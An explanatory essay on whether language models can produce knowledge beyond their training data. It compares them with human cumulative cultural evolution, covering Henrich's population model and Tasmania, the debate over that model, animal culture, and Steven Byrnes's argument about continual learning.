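# Whether language models can move far beyond their human training data, and how human cultural learning compares

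## What it means to go beyond the training data

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these networks mostly on human writing, including books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code. Researchers disagree about whether a system trained this way can discover things nobody had written down, and whether it could keep doing so for long, using each discovery to make the next. They usually compare it with humans, who developed writing, algebra and antibiotics without starting from an existing library. Much of the disagreement arises because people can use "beyond" to mean quite different kinds of novelty and "language model" to mean quite different machines.

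### How a language model learns

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the words "Water at sea level boils at 100 degrees", a network might assign a probability of 0.6 to "Celsius" and 0.2 to "Fahrenheit", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The next word in the text is "Celsius", so the training program records a loss of −ln 0.6, about 0.51. If the network had assigned "Celsius" a probability of only 0.1, the loss would have been 2.30. The program then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine how it turns input into output, to make the loss on this example slightly smaller. Pretraining repeats this step across a very large body of text and produces a base model.

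In symbols, the probability of a passage of T tokens is a product,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

and pretraining searches for weights that make the average of −log P(next token | earlier tokens) as small as possible, as Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, write it out. To produce text, a program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. The formula has no term for truth, so predicting a popular falsehood lowers the loss just as predicting a fact does. Nor does it lay down how the network should reach its predictions, and several of the disagreements start from that gap.

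After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but it can still use information in its current input, which is called in-context learning. If a user types that "dax" means red and "wug" means blue, then asks for the colour of a wug, a competent model will answer "blue", although no training text contained the rule. In a new conversation, the model will no longer have that rule. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the everyday example of a chatbot reading an uploaded file, which adds information to the input without changing the weights. A system would be doing continual learning if its weights changed lastingly as it worked and it built on those changes. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, describe in-context learning in base models as extrapolation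 from patterns in the training data, with the examples in the input directing the model to the patterns that apply. They consider this more than repetition but less than general reasoning.

After pretraining, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains the model further on whether its outputs pass an automatic check. For example, the model writes sixty attempts at a programming problem, and a test suite runs each one. The training program then changes the weights to make the tokens in the passing attempts more probable. Unlike pretraining, this doesn't directly reward resemblance to human writing, so a solution unlike any that a person has written gets full reward if it passes the tests. Researchers still dispute whether this gives a model abilities it didn't have after pretraining or mostly makes it more reliable at what it could already sometimes do.

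### Why "outside the training distribution" is ambiguous

In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke rejects the simplest argument that language models can't produce anything new. According to that argument, a network built to predict the most likely next token can only repeat its training data or, at best, reshuffle it. Goedecke replies that people also get their ideas by recombining earlier ones.

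Language models go beyond their training data in the literal sense that they produce word sequences not found in it. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that sequences of more than six words in generated text were almost always absent from the training text. But *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that, for sequences longer than four words, generated text was less novel than newly written human text, and larger models were less novel than smaller ones. One long run of boilerplate code in the output appeared about 213,000 times in the training set. Both studies measure only whether wording is new, so a paraphrase of an old idea can count as novel.

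Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, measure novelty as distance in meaning. A separate program turns each text into a list of numbers, φ, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The novelty of an output y is its distance from the nearest document d in the training corpus, calculated as the minimum over d of 1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)). They applied this measure to two families of small models whose whole training corpus is public. When models from the older family continued a passage by a human writer, their text was about as close to the corpus as fresh human writing was. Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that nonsense also scores as very novel, because it is far from everything in the corpus. On mathematics problems, they had to filter for correct answers before the scores were meaningful.

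Going beyond the training data can also be defined geometrically. Treat each training example as a point in space. The convex hull of the points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the shape of a rubber band stretched round pins on a board. A model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. Kimuya and colleagues claim that language models fail at any task that requires going outside the hull.

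In spaces of many dimensions, nearly every new point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull falls to zero unless the number of samples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is some 11 trillion samples, and even small images have hundreds of dimensions, so networks that classify images well are almost always extrapolating in this sense. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answered that the activity inside a trained network occupies a space of far fewer dimensions, where most test samples do lie inside the hull. He added that being inside it did not seem to be what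 mattered. The same network can therefore be interpolating in one space and extrapolating in another, so the claim that models cannot leave the hull has no definite meaning until the space is specified.

Kimuya and colleagues had a language model write scripts that generate measurements for a short-circuited circuit with diodes, then compared the output with readings from a real one. The generated data were far too clean. Voltage, current and resistance agreed to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohm, against 6 × 10⁻³ ohm in the laboratory. Even when the prompt included the full procedure, every generated voltage fell in the range where the diodes have almost no effect. This is good evidence that generated measurements can't replace real ones, but poor evidence about discovery, because the test covers only one circuit and a physicist couldn't know the noise in a particular sensor without measuring it either.

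The boundary of the training data is clear in toy problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses artificial letter puzzles. For a model trained on the input A P P L, it classes A P P L as in distribution, P A L P as a recombination of known parts, and A P P Y as out of distribution because it contains a new letter. In natural language, whether a problem counts as inside or outside depends on which aspects of the data one considers, as *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new tools, new laws and new goals among the things that can shift for language models. A question in plain English about a statute passed last week, for example, has familiar wording but new content. It is therefore more useful to ask what kind of new thing a system has produced than whether it has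 gone outside its training data.

### Four grades of novelty

The blogger Andy Masley argues that language models can easily produce new knowledge but may be unable to produce new concepts. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, he asked the model Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would pay for the renovation of Union Station in Washington. The answer, roughly half a billion, was probably a true belief that nobody had held before. Yet he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if its training text had contained no hint of them. New knowledge and new concepts are the middle two of four grades of novelty. The lowest is text that is new only in its wording, and the highest is a process that keeps adding concepts and results without a fixed stopping point. The history of the matrix, a rectangular table of numbers that mathematicians treat as a single object, has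 examples of all four.

MacTutor's *Matrices and determinants*, from the history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, describes a problem in the *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese text from between 200 and 100 BC. Three bundles of one type of corn, two of a second and one of a third make 39 measures; two, three and one make 34; one, two and three make 26. The problem is to find how many measures are in a bundle of each type. The author lays the numbers out in columns on a counting board and subtracts multiples of one column from another until a single unknown remains (the third type comes to 2¾ measures). Anyone can retell this problem with barrels of wine in place of corn, but the result would only be *new text*, meaning that every sentence would be new and readers would learn no mathematics that the original lacked.

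A *new result* is a true and previously unknown finding that can be stated in concepts already in the training data or, for people, in the existing literature. In 1858 the English mathematician Arthur Cayley proved that every two-by-two matrix satisfies an equation built from its own entries. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), then A² − 5A − 2I = 0, where I is the matrix that leaves others unchanged in multiplication, 5 is the sum of the diagonal entries and −2 is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3. Cayley also checked the three-by-three case but did not prove the theorem for larger matrices. Georg Frobenius proved it for square matrices of every size in 1878. The proof was hard, but Cayley already had all the concepts needed to state the theorem. Masley's toast sum is also a new result, though an easier one, because the grades sort kinds of novelty and do not measure difficulty.

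But the equation makes sense only after someone has thought of multiplying a table of numbers by itself. A *new concept* is an idea that is absent from the training data and that people can use to state further results. James Joseph Sylvester coined the word "matrix" in 1850, but he saw a matrix mainly as a source of determinants, which are single numbers computed from square blocks of a table. FAU DCN-AvH's *In search of the origins of matrix multiplication* calls his matrix a subordinate concept. Higham (2007), reviewing biographies of Sylvester and Cayley, credits Cayley with the idea that matrices have an algebra worth studying for its own sake. Cayley defined how to add, multiply and invert them, and later notions such as Sylvester's "nullity" of 1884 are properties of matrices as Cayley defined them.

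Even so, the boundary of this grade is unclear. In 1844, Gotthold Eisenstein was already adding and multiplying linear substitutions, each written as a single letter. According to the University of Oxford's *BO1 History of Mathematics Lecture X Linear algebra*, linear algebra has hardly any obvious starting points. Judging whether a machine has produced a new concept will probably be difficult for the same reason, since a historian can find precursors for nearly everything.

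*Open-ended accumulation* is the whole sequence, in which people keep discoveries and build on them with no necessary end point. A system that made brilliant discoveries but lost them all every evening would reach the third grade but not the fourth. In the human case, many discoveries were lost or overlooked for a time. The Chinese elimination method did not become widely known until the early nineteenth century, when Gauss used it to work out the orbit of an asteroid. Leibniz, who began working on systems of coefficients in 1678, tried more than fifty notations for them but published almost none of this work, and Laplace later used the same term as Leibniz, apparently without having read him. Frobenius seems not to have known Cayley's paper. Mathematicians nevertheless recovered or reinvented the missing work, textbooks standardized it during the twentieth century, and undergraduates now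 start where Cayley finished.

### Three systems under one name

People arguing about "language models" switch between three meanings of the term. The first is a base model, which has fixed weights, continues text, and cannot check what it writes. The argument from next-token prediction applies most directly to this kind of model.

The agents that companies sell in 2026 differ because their makers have trained them further by reinforcement learning and connected them to tools such as search engines, code interpreters and proof checkers. These tools can give an agent information that was in no training text, such as the fact that its program crashed or its proof failed at line 40. This makes it harder to tell how much of a discovery to credit to the model and how much to the tools. Goedecke remarks that a random number generator connected to a program that tests for primes would find new primes,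 but nobody would call the generator a mathematician. The comparison is fair only where the model's proposals are close to random. The model deserves most of the credit if one proposal in five passes the check, but the checker does if only one in ten million passes.

Another case is a population of models in which many copies work for a long time, write down what they find, and read one another's notes. Developers may also train successors on the best of the output. The stock of knowledge could grow even if each copy's weights stayed fixed.

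Even careful writers confuse different claims about going beyond the training data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a network that learns by imitation cannot acquire the human ability to keep learning over months and years. When a reader asked whether he meant only base models or also models after reinforcement learning, he admitted he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between separate claims. The distinction matters because a base model's failure is weak evidence about what an agent with a proof checker can do, and that agent's success does little to show that a thousand copies of it could carry on a science for a century.

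### The human comparison

People of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended roughly 11,700 years ago, had much the same brain design as people today, but they had no writing and no algebra. The stock of human skills and knowledge has grown because each generation inherited it and added to it, a process known as cumulative cultural evolution. No individual did this alone; Cayley had his friend Sylvester and two centuries of work on determinants to build on, and a child growing up alone on an island would not have invented the matrix. The fair counterpart of human civilisation may therefore be a population of models that keeps records over time, rather than a single model answering a single question.

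It is less clear what a single model corresponds to. Byrnes compares it with a student who studies a textbook for weeks. The connections in her brain change as she studies, so she comes to understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first, whereas the model processes every page with the same weights. A commenter on his post proposed that the learner is a lineage of models, each trained in light of how the previous one performed. The commenter accepts the awkward consequence that the developers who retrain the models become part of the learner. One could then no longer say that the machines were accumulating knowledge without people.

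There are four competing views on whether language models can move far beyond their training data. Byrnes holds that models cannot build on their own discoveries, because real understanding of new concepts has to be in the weights and the model's own work does not put it there. Others see language models as a technology for passing on culture, like writing and print, which spreads what people know but does not extend it. A more optimistic group argues that predicting human text does not limit a model to human ability, since predicting what a writer will put next can take more skill than the writer has. Others hold that culture made humans inventive, and that models trained on the written record already share in that culture.

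## How human knowledge grew without a new brain

Human knowledge grows because people copy one another, change some of what they copy, and pass on the changes that work. This doesn't require each generation to be more intelligent than the last. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the process produces tools, languages and sciences that no single person could have invented. Much of the evidence concerns tools of stone, bone and wood, which are the easiest of these to study because they survive in the ground.

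### Copying, changing and keeping

Hunters in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). They needed four kinds of wood, six other materials and seven tools, four of which they used only for making arrows. Suppose a maker ties the feathers on at a slight angle, perhaps by accident, and finds that his arrows fly straighter. An apprentice who copies the angle but botches the other 13 steps will end up with a bad arrow, so the improvement survives only if people copy the whole procedure fairly faithfully. For it to spread, they must also prefer to copy the maker whose arrows hit their targets. A generation later, everyone ties the feathers at an angle, and someone who learned to make arrows that way improves them again by finding a better glue.

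The process stops if any part is missing. If people copied perfectly, they would make the same arrow forever. If they chose whom to copy at random, good accidents would spread no faster than bad ones. If they copied too loosely, each generation would have to rediscover the angle.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues introduced the term "cumulative culture" in 1993 to explain why human skills had advanced so far beyond those of other animals. They called the way people keep an improvement and build on it the *ratchet effect*, after the toothed wheel that turns forward but not back.

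How faithful the copying has to be is uncertain. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a computer simulation with a sharp threshold. If individuals already learned from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of copying passed 0.85, where 1 is a perfect copy. If they started out learning mostly alone, fidelity had to be close to 1, though the modellers acknowledge that they set up the simulation to disfavour social learning. Real learners can manage with lower fidelity when they can work out how to make an object by looking at it, as with a simple pot. In laboratory experiments, researchers have asked chains of volunteers to make paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, each building on the last person's attempt. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of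 such work, the products are more likely to improve along the chain when volunteers can teach or talk to one another.

No single person invented the Fuegian arrow. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that innovation comes from whole societies, whose networks of people act as "collective brains". The paper lists lucky accidents, recombination of existing ideas and small improvements as the main sources of new ideas. How fast new ideas arrive depends on how much people mix, how accurately they learn from one another, and how much they differ in what they know and do. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares an innovator to a neuron, since no thought depends on any one neuron. The comparison probably fits arrows better than theorems, though even matrix algebra might well have been developed without Cayley, since Eisenstein had come close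 to it.

Muthukrishna and Henrich add that a collective brain makes each of its members more inventive, and they suggest this could help explain the large rise in IQ scores over time. Their own evidence is modest and includes a preliminary finding that languages with more speakers are more efficient. Researchers also dispute how much the growth of human knowledge depends on individual insight, and their argument centres on an experiment on improving a wheel.

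### Henrich's model of skill and population

Henrich's model quantifies the opposing effects of copying errors and selection. In the model, N people learn a skill such as net-making, and z measures how skilled each of them is. Every learner tries to copy the best person of the previous generation, whose skill is z_h, and most do worse. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail towards high skill. The curve peaks at α below z_h, so α is the typical loss in copying, while β measures how widely the attempts spread. A skill that is hard to learn has a large α, and one that learners interpret in many different ways has a large β.

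Henrich starts from the Price equation, which splits the change in average skill, Δz̄, into an effect of selection and an effect of copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) + E(fΔz),

where f is the relative attention that learners pay to each person. If they all copy the best person, the selection term is the gap between the best and the average, z_h − z̄. For N people whose skills follow the Gumbel curve, this gap averages β ln N. The copying term is −α + 0.577β, because the long tail pulls the mean of the curve above its peak by β times Euler's constant, about 0.577. Adding the terms gives

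Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Average skill therefore grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β = 7, the threshold is about 616 learners, and each learner has roughly one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the person they copy. In a group of 1,000, there is about a 60 per cent chance that at least one learner will surpass that person, and average skill rises by about 0.485β a generation. In a group of 300, the chance is only 24 per cent, and average skill falls by about 0.72β a generation. Learners in the smaller group are just as able, but because there are fewer of them, they produce fewer lucky successes for others to copy.

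The same population can be large enough for one skill and too small for another:

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed for growth | Change per generation at N = 1,000 | Change per generation at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +2.48β | +1.28β |
| 7 | 616 | +0.485β | −0.72β |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −1.52β | −2.72β |

The equation also implies that varied mistakes are useful. Raising β while holding α fixed always makes Δz̄ larger, because when learners make different mistakes, one is occasionally an improvement. When a skill is declining, Henrich expects the group to lose it gradually and settle on a technique that is easier to learn, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one.

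### Tasmania and the argument about population size

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Mainlanders 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and nets.

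Some of the difference seems to be due to loss. People in Tasmania were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear at around the same time, although one archaeologist thinks they came from the guts of butchered seals and that the Tasmanians may never have fished. Stone tools became slightly finer. The model predicts this mixture, because a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 can make a difficult skill decline while an easy one keeps improving. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could learn a given skill from one another.

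Other archaeologists had suggested that fishing and warm clothing were not worth the effort in Tasmania's climate. Henrich compares the Tasmanians with the Fuegians, who lived further south in a similar but colder place and had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn capes. There were at least twice as many Fuegians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. Henrich also argues against random loss, in which a small group forgets a skill because the few people who have it happen not to pass it on. Such accidents wouldn't affect difficult skills more than easy ones, and over thousands of years people should have reinvented what they had lost.

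In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and its application. They dispute the model's assumption that everyone copies the best person. In simulations where learners copy the majority, or only their parents, they found no link between population size and skill, and they interpret the ethnographic evidence as showing that children in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents. They also dispute that a group which loses its best people must turn to simpler techniques. If its daily catch fell from 100 fish to 90, the group could practise more, trade, eat something else or accept the smaller catch.

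Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped making bone points, the Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, and performed funeral rites, all of which were harder to learn. If the model were right, they should have lost those harder skills first.

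Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that other models without the disputed assumption lead to similar predictions. They argue that children in small-scale societies learn first from their parents and then from anyone who is visibly better. Among the Aka, foragers of central Africa, young people learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

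They also point out that Henrich's original paper allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person a proportion p of the time and their parents otherwise, Δz̄ is p times as large and the threshold does not change. But this result assumes that children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as other learners do, lasting progress depends mainly on the pN people who copy the expert. With p = 0.1, the threshold of 616 would rise to roughly 6,000, more than the population of Tasmania.

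The two sides also disagree about comparisons between living or recorded societies. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two of them supported the model. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. Henrich and colleagues answer that many of these studies counted the members of a group when they should have counted everyone who exchanges techniques, including neighbours. The point is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody can count the people who exchanged techniques in the Pleistocene.

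Results also vary with how people live. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does.

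Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. Vaesen and colleagues maintained their criticism in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), whose subtitle lists the Tasmanian effect among "red herrings". Laboratory experiments do support the model, as volunteers in larger or partially connected groups are more likely to build on one another's solutions. The model plausibly explains how isolation could make a group lose its hardest skills, but the evidence that this happened in Tasmania is weak, and population size is only one of several influences.

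### When the process began, and what brains did

Toolmaking seems to be far older than cumulative culture. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates statistically that the first Oldowan tools (simple stone flakes and the cores they came from) were made between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the knowledge.

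Paige and Perreault (2024, *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*) studied the complexity of stone tools across 3.3 million years and date the start of cumulative culture to the Middle Pleistocene. The tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago (Bownds, 2024, *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene*). Other evidence fits this date, including hearths, controlled fire, and wooden structures that people built from logs cut with stone blades fixed to handles (ASU News, 2024, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*).

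If these dates are right, our ancestors made stone tools for well over two million years without improving them much. They may have copied one another all that time, which would mean that copying alone was not enough for a ratchet. Or culture may explain less of the early record than archaeologists usually assume. *The acheulean handaxe* raises this possibility for handaxes, which changed very slowly until they disappeared between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. The date of 600,000 years is also uncertain because it rests on stone tools, and earlier people might have accumulated skills with wood or fibre that left no trace.

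Whether knowledge grew without a new brain depends on the period in question. Cumulative culture may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated, in which case the people who started it were not modern humans. Their descendants' brains may have changed a good deal, and culture may have been part of the cause, since individuals who could learn more from others would have had an advantage. Fossil skulls preserve the size and outer shape of a brain but not its wiring, so much about these changes remains speculative.

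One hypothesis is that a late biological upgrade, perhaps to working memory or causal reasoning, explains why tools changed faster after the handaxes. *The Acheulean handaxe* points out a problem with dating the upgrade to about 100,000 years ago. Signs of modern behaviour appear at scattered African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanish between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later return. A genetic improvement would explain why they appeared but not why they vanished.

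There is good reason to think that the human brain's capacity for learning has changed little in the last 30,000 years or so. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians had settled the continent by then, long before writing existed. Their descendants learn to read, do algebra and carry out research just as other people do, so the ability was presumably there before the populations separated. Small genetic changes may have occurred since then, but they can't explain the development of writing and linear algebra, since people from every population can learn both in childhood.

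### Animals accumulate too

Until about ten years ago, most researchers thought accumulation set human culture apart. The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman now argue that other species' cultures accumulate too, and that human culture is special because it is open-ended. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already proposed open-endedness as a possible explanation. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives three of Morgan's examples of accumulation in other species. A young leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and after millions of years the colonies' fungus differs genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whales' songs spread between groups and grow more complex. Chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions.

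These examples differ in strength. In the ants' case, the lasting change is in the fungus's genes, and the queen needn't learn anything from her mother, so this is closer to inheritance than to cultural learning. Whale song is better evidence, because whales copy one another's songs. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a new way of using a tool that arose when several chimpanzees watched one another and combined what each had tried. Others in the group then picked it up. This is a collective invention, but the researchers saw it by chance in one of three control groups, and a ratchet would require further improvements built on it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that most animal cases lack the sustained growth in complexity found in human culture, and that their status remains controversial.

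Morgan and Feldman argue that animals' ways of thinking limit what their cultures can become. Morgan illustrates this with the breakfast he makes for his sons. He has to fetch the pots, combine the ingredients in the right order, cook them while stirring and checking the temperature, and serve the result. Each of these is a subgoal with its own steps. An animal that can't hold one goal inside another can't learn such a procedure, however often it watches, and its culture will stop growing once its members have found the best short procedures.

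Morgan and Feldman also compare human culture with two biological systems. Animals can pass on chemical marks that affect how genes work, and parents can influence their young through the conditions they provide. Both kinds of change can accumulate over generations, but they eventually stop. According to Morgan and Feldman, human culture can keep accumulating indefinitely.

That last claim goes beyond what anyone can observe, since the record shows only that human culture hasn't stopped growing so far. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, gives a reason why it might slow. Each generation must learn what is already known before adding to it, and the more there is to learn, the less time remains for adding. People have so far kept adding knowledge partly by changing how they learn.

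### Writing, schools, specialists and science

In Henrich's model, learners copy people they can watch. Writing lets them learn from people who are far away or dead, which in effect increases N. It also lowers α, because a written procedure keeps all 14 steps even if the teacher forgets one. If writing halved α in the example above and left β unchanged, the number of learners needed for growth would fall from 616 to 19. These figures are only illustrative. Writing helps less with skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing how far a piece of wood will bend before it snaps.

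Writing can preserve an idea without spreading it, as happened with the Chinese method of elimination and Leibniz's unpublished notes. In the model's terms, a text that nobody reads adds nothing to N.

Schools reduce the burden of learning that Mesoudi describes. A teacher can leave out the false starts, put the material in a sensible order and correct mistakes as they happen, so a student can learn in a week what took its discoverers decades. Textbooks similarly condense and organize whole fields. Schooling also makes children less dependent on what their parents know, so a child whose parents can't do algebra can still learn it from a teacher.

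Specialisation lets a smith who doesn't have to hunt practise his craft every day, and a society of specialists can hold far more skills than any of its members could learn. But fewer people learn each skill, so N for that skill goes down. Vaesen and colleagues argue against Henrich's model that larger societies tend to have more specialists, so a link between population and complex tools could come from practice. Specialisation also puts skills at risk, because if only five people know how to cast bronze, one epidemic may be enough to end bronze-casting. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Ben-Oren and colleagues in which specialisation enlarged a population's repertoire but could make it less able to withstand a sudden fall in numbers.

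Scientific institutions mainly improve selection. Learners often can't see skill directly, so they judge it by results. In an appendix, Henrich gives the example of a hunter's success, which depends on how he pursues his prey, how long his arrows are, and luck. Young hunters who copy the most successful man will copy his useless habits along with his useful ones. Selection acts more weakly on a habit when the link between the habit and success is weaker. An experiment strengthens that link by changing one thing at a time. Publication and replication let people who have never met the discoverer check the result, and a mathematical proof lets readers check every step without trusting its author.

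In *What makes us smart*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) call political, legal and scientific arrangements of this kind "epistemic institutions" and argue that they can turn mindless mobs into wise crowds. Such institutions also encourage some ways of reasoning and suppress others. For example, a court that accepts trial by ordeal teaches people a different idea of what counts as evidence than a court that demands witnesses.

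*Complexity and technological evolution* cites Lehman's early count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields. The number began to rise with the scientific revolution. The paper notes that such a count does not show that knowledge was becoming more complex, and printing and population growth probably also contributed to the rise. But the rise took place over a few centuries, too short a time for evolution to have redesigned the brain.

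## The view that models cannot build on their own discoveries

Steven Byrnes thinks that language models can help people come up with ideas but can't keep knowledge growing on their own. He laid the groundwork for this argument in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, whose title refers to a feared sudden leap in AI abilities. He made the argument more specific in a March 2026 post, which started a long technical dispute.

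### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes divides progress into the *generation* of new ideas, the *selection* of good ones, and the *open-ended accumulation* of further ideas on top of those. Biological evolution works this way, with mutation generating variety and survival selecting from it. Byrnes thinks science, technology and individual learning do too.

Byrnes was answering Quintin Pope, who had argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they can pass on far more information. Language models can also pass on a great deal, so Pope saw no reason to expect AI abilities to leap ahead as human abilities had. Byrnes objected that this argument covers how ideas are generated and spread but leaves out how good ones are selected. Without selection, a system that spreads more ideas also spreads more nonsense, such as the misleading AI-generated pictures that have turned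 up in search results.

His main example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. The chess program AlphaZero also improved without new data, by playing against itself, but its software included a chess simulator that always determined who had won. AI systems can now do something similar in mathematics with Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but people developed nearly all of mathematics without such a program.

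A commenter on Byrnes's later post objected that babies locked in a building would not even learn to talk. This is true, so the mathematicians' education is part of the experiment. But pretraining gives a language model an education too, so the comparison still works if the question is whether the mathematicians and the model can make further progress after that education.

### Judging ideas with and without new evidence

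Byrnes distinguishes selection by new outside evidence, such as experimental results, from what he calls discernment, which is judging whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what is already known. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, because it does not understand what it produces. Mathematicians without proof assistants use only discernment, and most research uses both.

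Discernment is different from quickness. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics, felt slow and clumsy beside colleagues who learned new ideas easily. Byrnes, following a blogger called JonahS, credits Grothendieck's success to an exceptional sense of which concepts were right. Someone with this sense can stay dissatisfied with a confused explanation for years, until they find a better one.

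Pope had argued that a system can teach itself if it is better at recognizing good answers than at producing them. It could write a hundred answers, score them and train on the best. Byrnes thinks this overlooks the important fact that discernment also improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. A system whose scoring never improved would presumably stop learning once all its answers met its standards.

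Byrnes calls outside evidence the fuel of research and discernment its "engine and steering wheel", because someone has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what the result means. He notes that some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. In his own field, neuroscience, the data he needs are often already in published papers but have not been analysed well. He therefore rejects counting an AI's experiments as a way to tell how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. Discernment also matters in law, military strategy and moral philosophy because no proof assistant can check the work.

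Byrnes considers the objection that people have made little progress in these fields, which would suggest that human discernment achieves little without evidence. He thinks the objection has some truth but is overstated. Mathematics is also a less pure example of discernment without evidence than he suggests, because readers can check a written proof, and this comes close to an outside check. Cayley's decision to give matrices their own algebra is a better example, because no proof could have shown that it was worth the trouble.

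Byrnes accepted that language models have some discernment. A chatbot can give a decent opinion on whether an idea is plausible, and models that reason in writing often stop to correct themselves. But he thought they lacked selection that accumulates. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and whoever writes the next textbook can leave it out. When a model corrects an error, the correction lasts only as long as the conversation. Byrnes wrote this when OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model, and he allowed that models might have all three ingredients within a year.

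### Why copying a learner does not make one

Byrnes argues in the 2026 post that a network cannot acquire continual learning by imitation. By continual learning he means the ability to acquire new ways of thinking, not just remember new facts, to build on those ways of thinking without a fixed limit, and to work out things that nobody around the learner has demonstrated. He says that no system of notes could make a 15-year-old equal to the expert she might become after 20 years in a field.

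His example of a true learner is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect from making move a in situation s. After each move, the training program computes a better-informed estimate,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the possible next moves a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network valued a move at 5, then scored 1 point and reached a situation whose best move it values at 6. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The program changes the weights to bring the old estimate slightly closer to 6.4, and it repeats this millions of times.

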